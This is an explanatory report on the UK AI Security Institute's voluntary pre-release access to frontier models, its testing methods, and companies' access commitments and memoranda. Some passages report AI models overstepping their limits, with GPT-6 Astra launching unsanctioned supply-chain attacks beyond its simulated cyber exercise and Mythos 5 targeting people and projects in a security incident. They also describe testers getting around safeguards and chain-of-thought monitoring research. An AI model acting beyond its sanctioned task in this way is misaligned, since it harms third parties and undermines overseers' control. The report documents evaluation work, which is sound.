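# What Frontier AI Companies and the UK Government Gain from Voluntary Model Access

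## The AI Security Institute, model access and how a pre-release test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and tries to test them before their public release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have let it do so. No British law requires them to, so the arrangement lasts only as long as both sides find it worthwhile. Its value depends largely on practical matters, especially how deep the testers' access is and how many days they have.

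### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small unit the government set up in 2023. That June, ministers announced that three companies had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. In November, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the government replaced the taskforce with a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government chose this mission because most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

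On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and they added a team on criminal misuse (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The change came amid some controversy because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. Security was within its scope from the start, and its advertised research areas still include loss of human control over AI systems. They do not include bias in AI outputs, which was an early priority in 2023.

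The institute's parent department has changed too. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the Prime Minister divided that department's functions among other ministries. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office on its official government page, but its own website still carries the old department's name.

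The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented this as a single sum with no annual rate. Some of the senior staff have worked at the companies, including Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who used to lead a team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI.

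Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By April 2026 the total had passed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister.

### What the institute has no power to do

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, to block a release or to certify a model as safe.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute relies on the goodwill of companies and that only legislation could change this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The report lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee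 that testers will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident.

The committee counted the institute's lack of power to restrict or halt a release as a separate gap. The omission was deliberate. The institute's 2023 founding paper stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Certification is slightly different, because a new law would not by itself make it possible. Ilott and Leung, who then ran the institute, insisted that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. The reason is partly scientific. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the AI Security Institute's methods from its first year or so, staff judged the science too young to support confident assurances that a system is safe. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous,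 but failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since a better tester, or one with more time, might have found it.

### How deep access can go

Model access can mean anything from typing questions into a public chatbot to holding a copy of the model.

The most limited form of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. Testers there see the finished product with all its protections working. AISI regularly tests released models to follow the state of the art and to have a baseline for new models. But this kind of access has two drawbacks. The public is already exposed to any danger the testers find, and when the model refuses a request, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability to help or its protections blocked the answer.

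Access to an early version removes the first drawback, because the company can still change the model or delay it. AISI has had this kind of access repeatedly, including to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before the public release in 2026. In a Commons debate in May 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, the government's spokesman said that AISI had "engaged with" all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos model, though that phrase is looser than "tested". An early version may differ from the one that is released. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on early versions, which arrive sooner and so allow more time, but it said that how similar they must be to the released model is an open question.

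The second drawback, the ambiguity of a refusal, goes away only when the company switches its safeguards off. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and surround it with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous material. The AI Security Institute has asked for a "helpful only" version of the model, which tries to comply with any request, alongside the version the company plans to release. It has also asked to be able to turn the surrounding safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen tasks. The government needs to know the model's full abilities because an attacker who gets past the safeguards will be able to use them.

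AISI has tested models with at least some of their safeguards turned off. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers reported running the model with its cyber classifiers off. Two months later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described testing those two models and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, against a simulated company network with "cyber safeguards disabled". Neither description proves that AISI received a helpful-only version, since a model without its classifiers may still have its trained refusals. The testers also warned that the network results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Checking whether the safeguards hold requires a separate test with them on.

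That separate test goes better if the company tells the testers how the protections work. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the company's specialists before and during a test, covering the safeguards in place or planned, the best ways of drawing out the model's abilities, and the results of the company's internal tests. Testers who know what a classifier looks for can go straight to its likely blind spots, when they might otherwise spend most of the available time guessing. AISI reports "privileged access" to developers' approaches, and ministers say that AISI suggests improvements to safeguards, so it clearly receives some information of this kind. But these descriptions are too broad to show whether it gets a short briefing or full documentation.

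The deepest form of access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it freely and study what happens inside it, all without the developer seeing. AISI needs no permission to do this with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. It recently compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks, and found that they performed like the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. For closed models, AISI's published requests stop at fine-tuning through the company's own systems and guarantees that the company will not log testers' queries, neither of which lets testers look inside the model. The guarantees matter because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless.

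### One test, from notice to release

*Early lessons* describes how AISI runs a test. AISI called parts of the scheme a pilot, so details may have changed, but the outline is a good guide.

Staff do much of the work before the company hands over anything. They choose the tasks, decide how to score them, fix the comparisons they will make and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. Research directors and outside advisers review all this in advance. The AI Security Institute likens the practice to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before seeing the data. Preparing this way guards against picking flattering or alarming results afterwards, and it saves days when a release is imminent.

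The company then tells AISI that a model is coming. AISI gives the company and the exercise separate code names and restricts knowledge of both to people on a named list. The company gives the testers access to the model, and its engineers brief them. Because testing is voluntary, the company decides when the testing window opens and sets the release date that closes it.

AISI chooses its tests based on the harms it is worried about. In its first year, the main subjects were chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks, harm to society, models acting on their own, and the strength of safeguards. For each, staff try to work out how a model's ability could lead to actual harm, then test the steps along that path. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them. Some steps are too dangerous to try for real, so the testers use a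 harmless substitute and have to show that it is a fair one. The tests also need to cover a range of areas, because AISI found that performance could vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a poor score in one is weak evidence about the rest.

Testers begin with automated runs. They put hundreds of questions to the model, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. The experts also mark answers themselves to check the grader. Other tasks give the model software tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, it must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, which makes scoring simple. Testers can give partial marks on long tasks to see how close a model is to an ability it does not yet have.

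The GPT-6 Astra test was one of these automated tests. AISI wanted to know whether the model, when told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack targets outside it. Several AI systems had recently done so in reality. The testers had other language models simulate the whole scenario so that no real system was at risk. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through the software or suppliers it depends on.

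Throughout, the testers try to get the best performance from the model by rewording prompts, adjusting settings and adding tools. This takes money as well as time. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyber attacks. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised the warning as "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Tests can also overstate a model's ability if staff tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

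Worrying or surprising results lead to slower work by people. AISI arranged its tests in tiers:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tailored attempts to draw out abilities, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

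In expert probing, or red teaming, a specialist works directly with the model and may take it through the defined steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad aim such as making a lot of money and watch how far it gets. This is far more realistic than a question set, but it takes a lot of labour, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. The volunteer trials resemble medical trials. Some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the difference between the two groups' results shows how much the model adds.

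Running the three tiers one after another would take a month or more, and a company with a launch date may not offer that much time. A shorter window leaves mostly tier 1 results, which AISI says have low accuracy and give little confidence that testers have found the model's upper limit. If the quick tests miss an ability, testers also have no prompt to run the slower tests that might have found it. AISI named such false negatives as an unsolved problem. Shallow access makes them more likely, because a model that refuses to answer in tier 1 can look just like one that is unable to answer.

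When the testing window closes, staff fill in the report, check it and send their findings to the company, ideally early enough for it to act on them. The company needs enough detail to trust the findings and fix the faults, but AISI does not want to reveal its full methods. When *Early lessons* was published, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security. There was also no agreed pass mark. The institute hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold and what should follow. Without those definitions, a company can accept the results and still disagree about what to do.

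The company then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model as it stands. AISI has no formal say in that decision. Users may later gain abilities that the testers never saw, either because developers add tools such as web search or because outsiders discover new ways around the safeguards. AISI has argued for fresh tests after any such change, and if the model is closed, it may again need the company's help to run them.

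## What was promised in 2023 and what companies delivered

AISI's access to unreleased models began with a promise that three chief executives made to the Prime Minister in 2023. The government never published the terms of the promise, and within a year MPs were asking which companies had broken it. The companies' record has improved since then, but ministers still keep much of it secret.

### The Downing Street meeting

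On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of what AI might do for the British economy, Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the safety summit he was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let British officials test their companies' latest models before release.

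The joint statement of the same day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), doesn't mention access to models. It says the chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the Frontier AI Taskforce was then called, and describes the safety measures under discussion as "voluntary actions that labs are considering". TIME's sources may still be right, since a joint statement contains only what everyone is ready to publish. But the evidence for the promise is limited to their anonymous recollections and what Sunak announced three weeks later.

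Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech*, which opened the conference on 12 June, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for use in research and safety work. He said the aim was to build better tests and to understand the opportunities and risks of these systems.

A company could arguably keep the promise of "early or priority access" without ever handing over an unreleased model. "Early" access naturally means access before release, but "priority" access could mean, for instance, higher usage limits on a model already on sale. Sunak also left open which models he meant, how long before launch the testers would get them and what they could do with them.

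According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the deal meant. Officials first asked for the model weights, which the companies considered unacceptable. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, democratic or not. It soon became clear that a chat interface would be enough for the tests the government planned. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

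The companies could still watch the tests, which ran on their own servers. As a compromise, they agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their prompts. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them. But the episode had shown that the companies would decide what "access" meant. Officials concluded that keeping the companies' goodwill mattered more than pressing them, because without it the institute would have nothing to test.

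### What ten companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Sunak (2023) made a larger claim at the end of the November summit, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

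The published text behind this announcement is the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of what a session concluded. It names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the European Union also took part. According to the statement, they all "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The rest of the wording is just as noncommittal, with participants acknowledging, governments planning, and everyone sharing an ambition to put the outcome into practice. The most definite line on timing is that tests for dangerous abilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement does not commit any company to giving anyone a model.

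The statement is also less favourable to Britain than Sunak's speech implied. It gives governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies are American, Mistral AI is French, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, so for most of them that role falls to the US government. Another sentence preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy the models, which gives Britain some standing but no claim to early access.

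The UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described a "ground-breaking plan" and quoted Hassabis and Amodei in support. Hassabis was excited about the new institute and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. In the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

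Some reporters noticed the gap at once. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, called the access announcement "light on details" and said Sunak had not explained how it differed from the June promise, if it did. Sunak also would not comment on whether governments would get model weights or only a connection to the company's servers. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, though nothing in the published text binds anyone.

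### The dispute of spring 2024

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that companies had mostly not provided the access they had promised. According to a summary of its findings in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, described in the newsletter as the most powerful language model then available to the public, without leaving AISI time to test it first.

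The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should only have to comply with American rules. That position fits the Bletchley text fairly well, although the newsletter pointed out that the US government had by then agreed to test models jointly with the UK. People at other companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and delaying launches.

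AISI's own account was more positive but did not contradict the report. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, said the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment but did not name it. It also mentioned "real engagement" from leading companies since Bletchley and promised more news later. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that AISI had examined it before launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known.

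AISI published its first results in the same month, using models that were already public. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the institute named the five models after colours and did not identify their developers. Outsiders could not tell from the results which companies were cooperating.

A few days later, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI could not access unreleased models. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the MPs wrote that this, if true, would "undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". They asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested. They also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee's press notice, carried by Wired-GOV,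 also referred to "suggestions", so the MPs do not seem to have had firm evidence.

### Broken word or inflated announcement

The MPs assumed that the companies had agreed to something definite. That is a reasonable assumption, at least for the three that went to Downing Street. TIME's sources remembered each chief executive agreeing to access before release, and the companies contributed to the wording that Sunak read out. When journalists asked in 2024 why the testing was not happening, the companies cited difficulty, jurisdiction and delay. None said it had made no promise, though that would have been the obvious answer if it were true.

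Sunak may instead have announced more than he had secured. He was hosting the first summit of its kind and wanted results to show for it, and the text his own government published contains no promise of access. In the comments on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one reader suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley testing session, which was "devoid of specific commitments". Another thought there had probably been a handshake agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, but that it would be incorrect to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The newsletter's author then rewrote the opening to describe the evidence more clearly. The companies' failure to deny an agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because publicly contradicting a Prime Minister is risky.

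Whether a company broke its word seems to depend on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the June commitment, and Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 without British tests is hard to reconcile with "early" access or with what Amodei reportedly agreed to in person. Anthropic could argue that it promised "early or priority" access, but that defence is legalistic. Meta was not at the Downing Street meeting, and Sunak did not name it in June. The case that Meta broke its word relies on Sunak's description of Bletchley rather than the text itself, as does the case against xAI, Microsoft and the rest. None of the companies was under a binding obligation.

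### Sixteen models by November 2024

Access improved within months. In November 2024, AISI reported that it had evaluated 16 models, and Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute on testing. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the officials said companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". Officials also hoped to work with more companies, and the legislation the government was then promising would make that easier.

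The total of 16 models tested is a poor measure of early access because it includes models that were already public. TIME counted at least three that AISI had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the tests of their models in documents they published at launch. That leaves up to 13 models that AISI either tested after release or tested early without anyone disclosing it.

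Even so, the increase from one company to three was a real change. The two companies that had made the June promise but had not given access by the spring had now let British testers examine a model before its launch. One of them was Anthropic, although Clark had recently called such testing very difficult.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their institutes' testing compatible, and in August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before deployment. Ilott and Leung reported several joint exercises by November. When the two institutes tested a version of Claude together, they found it better than any model they had previously tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and testers could routinely get around its safeguards. Joint testing partly answered the complaint about having to satisfy each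 country separately, since one exercise could serve two governments.

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Meanwhile, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, 16 companies accepted the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government published them on 21 May 2024, and its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

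According to the law firm Freshfields, the main duties were for each company to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, companies also agreed to explain how outside bodies, including governments, take part in assessing risks. They may withhold details that would make a risk worse, or that would expose commercial secrets for too little public benefit, though governments should still get more detail than the public.

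None of this commits companies to giving AISI a model before release. Sunak's June announcement was about giving government testers access to models, whereas the Seoul text is mostly about how companies manage risks and what they tell the public. The difference matters in the best-documented dispute so far, which concerns Google.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card, its term for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this also broke an earlier pledge. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

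Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier, as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document that reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

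It was unclear until August whether AISI was one of those testers. That month, the campaign group PauseAI UK organised an open letter to Hassabis. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

Sixty parliamentarians from several parties had signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) when it was published on 29 August, and it now lists 63. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of breaching the trust of governments and the public. They objected that the safety information was late and meagre, and that Google refused to confirm whether AISI had taken part. They also argued that calling a model experimental did not release Google from its obligations once the public could use it.

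*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories also asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". This was accurate, but without the date of AISI's tests, a reader would probably assume that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 before its public release.

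The lawmakers' strongest complaint was about disclosure. Google had agreed to explain how outside bodies are involved in its risk assessments, but for five months it did not say whether AISI had been involved. The exception for commercial secrets can hardly cover a name that Google eventually gave to a journalist. The lawmakers' complaint about lateness was weaker, because they asked Google in the same letter to set a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the Seoul text had not set one.

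Giving AISI the model after launch did not in itself break the Seoul commitments either, but it is much harder to reconcile with the promise of June 2023. By spring 2024, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies known to have delivered on that promise, but this evidently did not guarantee that AISI would get its next model before launch.

Other companies also published late or published little. TIME noted that xAI had released no safety report for its Grok 4 model and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby. However, in September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all still sharing models with British and American testers.

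### What ministers will confirm

The official count of tested models has become less informative over time. In October 2025, Narayan put it at over 30, covering tests before and after deployment. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, reported more than 30 that December in *Our 2025 year in review*, and Narayan still gave the figure as over 30 in April 2026. AISI presumably tested more models in those six months, so the figure is best read as a minimum. It can't be used to calculate how often companies grant early access.

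Ministers have also avoided breaking the figure down by company. In January 2026 an MP assumed that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. In March Narayan (2026) gave the same reply to a question about xAI's Grok.

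Narayan was more forthcoming in July, when he told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Charlie Maynard, a member of the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether that meant all the models or some of them. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but "for the recent models we have evaluated all the core frontier models" from those companies. The exchange is in the transcript of the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

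This is the strongest official claim of delivery so far, but Narayan did not define "core", gave no list and spoke for only three companies. Maynard also questioned how useful the access was. He said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the companies' own safety documents and offered the committee more detail. Both accounts can be true, since a company can hand over a model before launch and still leave too little time for AISI to finish testing it.

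Narayan himself called Britain's ability to access the models "very tenuous". Two months later the White House asked American companies to withhold models from British testers, so his July statement does not show what access Britain had in the autumn.

The table compares the promises of access with what is publicly known about delivery. "Unknown" means neither ministers nor AISI has disclosed whether tests took place before release.

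| Company | Promise of access | To May 2024 | Rest of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Early or priority access", June 2023; Bletchley text, November 2023 | Gemini Ultra before release, according to TIME | Unknown | Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release on 25 March; Gemini 3 before release, according to an MP's question | Recent "core" models before release, according to the minister in July |
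| OpenAI | Same as Google DeepMind | None, according to Politico | o1 before release | Still sharing models in September, according to Hersey; timing unknown | Recent "core" models, according to the minister in July; GPT-6 Astra before release |
| Anthropic | Same as Google DeepMind | None, according to Politico; Claude 3 released without British tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | Still sharing models in September, according to Hersey; timing unknown | Recent "core" models, according to the minister in July; short window for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Maynard |
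| Meta | Bletchley text only | None, according to Politico | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Bletchley text only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; minister declined in March to discuss Grok |
| Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Bletchley text only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

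## Written terms, confidentiality and the right to publish

In 2025 the British government began putting its dealings with the companies in writing, signing memoranda of understanding (MoUs), or statements of intended cooperation, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The memoranda are more formal than the promises of 2023, but none obliges a company to provide a model before release or settles who may publish test results. Companies and officials deal with those matters privately, so outsiders have to infer many of the actual terms from what AISI publishes. Since August 2026, its publications have included unwelcome findings about two named models and about AISI itself.

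### The published agreements

The three memoranda are mostly about public services, science and economic growth. Anthropic's memorandum covers AISI's work in one bullet point, and the other two each cover it in a short section.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed the earliest of them on 13 February 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it the next day. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers AISI in a single sentence, which states that the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and will work together to reduce those risks. The word "continue" suggests an existing arrangement, which the memorandum does not describe.

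OpenAI's memorandum followed in July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) makes one firm commitment on safety, that the company and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks" and to mitigate them. The specific measures all follow the words "may include", so OpenAI could decline every one without departing from the text. They are a larger partnership with AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards.

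Google DeepMind gave the most. It is to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December. It will also exchange technical information with AISI on topics including signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks.

In June 2023 Sunak promised "early or priority access", but the 2025 memorandum omits "early". This may just be loose drafting. But the two sides signed the text less than four months after parliamentarians had attacked Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AISI received only after launch. The memorandum does not specify whether AISI gets access before release, whom it has priority over, or whether "technical access" includes versions with the safeguards off.

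On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, this one about research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. One of the first topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe the agreement as focused on "foundational security and safety research". This is the only one of these arrangements whose announcement mentions publication. But a joint publication needs both sides' consent, and a research paper on monitoring would not tell readers whether Google's next model is safe.

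The Microsoft partnership is the hardest to assess because the two announcements describe its aims but not its terms. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* has a few sentences on methods for evaluating dangerous abilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers its British agreement and one with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. It refers to "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" under the two agreements together, but the passage on Britain alone is about research. ITPro's headline, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, therefore goes a little further than Microsoft did, at least on the British agreement.

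| Agreement | What the company is to do with AISI | Testing before release | Legally binding | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continue joint research on capabilities and risks | No mention | No | No end date, no exit clause |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Collaborate on understanding and reducing risks; specific steps "may" follow | No mention | No | No end date, no exit clause |
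| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Provide "priority technical access"; exchange technical information; do joint research | No mention | No | After 36 months, no exit clause |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Research test methods and safeguards; work together on testing its models | No mention | Announcements give no terms | Announcements give no terms |

The memoranda don't need exit clauses because they create no legal duty, so either side can stop cooperating at any time without notice or penalty. The 36-month term in Google DeepMind's memorandum, which runs to about December 2028, shows how long the signatories expected the arrangement to last but doesn't require them to stay.

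The government promises the companies just as little. It does not commit to testing quickly, keeping secrets or sharing its findings. The memoranda also leave future government purchasing unaffected, so ministers cannot openly reward access with contracts. Google's memorandum adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts.

A memorandum signed by a minister and a chief executive still has some use. Their signatures make walking away more embarrassing, and officials can quote the text when a company is slow to cooperate. But the text is vague on the points that matter to testers.

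### The agreements behind them

The three memoranda do not cover opening accounts for the testers, switching off the classifiers or deciding what happens to the results, all of which a test requires. Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, meaning that it does not affect any separate contract. A company could therefore have both a non-binding memorandum and a binding non-disclosure agreement with the government, but the phrase is standard legal wording and does not prove that such a contract exists.

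The public has learned about the working terms in pieces, beginning with the 2023 compromise on logs and classified information. In September 2025 AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. The companies are unlikely to have shared those without some promise of confidentiality. AISI has also described itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can turn off developers' cyber classifiers.

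The most specific terms to emerge so far come from an investigation after a security incident in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a small number of researchers on each side analyse the unredacted records of what the model had done. A larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. These rules applied to both organisations and probably protected outsiders as well as Anthropic, since the published extracts blank out the names of people and projects that the model had targeted.

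The biggest unknown is whether a company can block or edit an AISI report. Other evaluators have worked under that condition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed at the top that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that METR had made only minor changes after the company's comments. Readers can take this into account when they judge the review. AISI's public account of the July incident includes no such statement, so readers can't tell whether the company had the right to block or edit it.

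METR expected different terms for its later work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Even with a contractual right to publish, AISI would not be fully independent, because the company decides whether there will be a next test. Concern about losing access may influence how AISI describes a fault or how long it waits before publishing, even if no one invokes a veto. Companies are also under some pressure to keep providing access, because cutting off a government tester after a critical report would make it look as if they had something to hide.

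### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A description of how a classifier works is useful to a rival and even more useful to someone trying to get past it. A competitor who learns a release date can time its own launch to match, which is presumably one reason AISI gives models code names.

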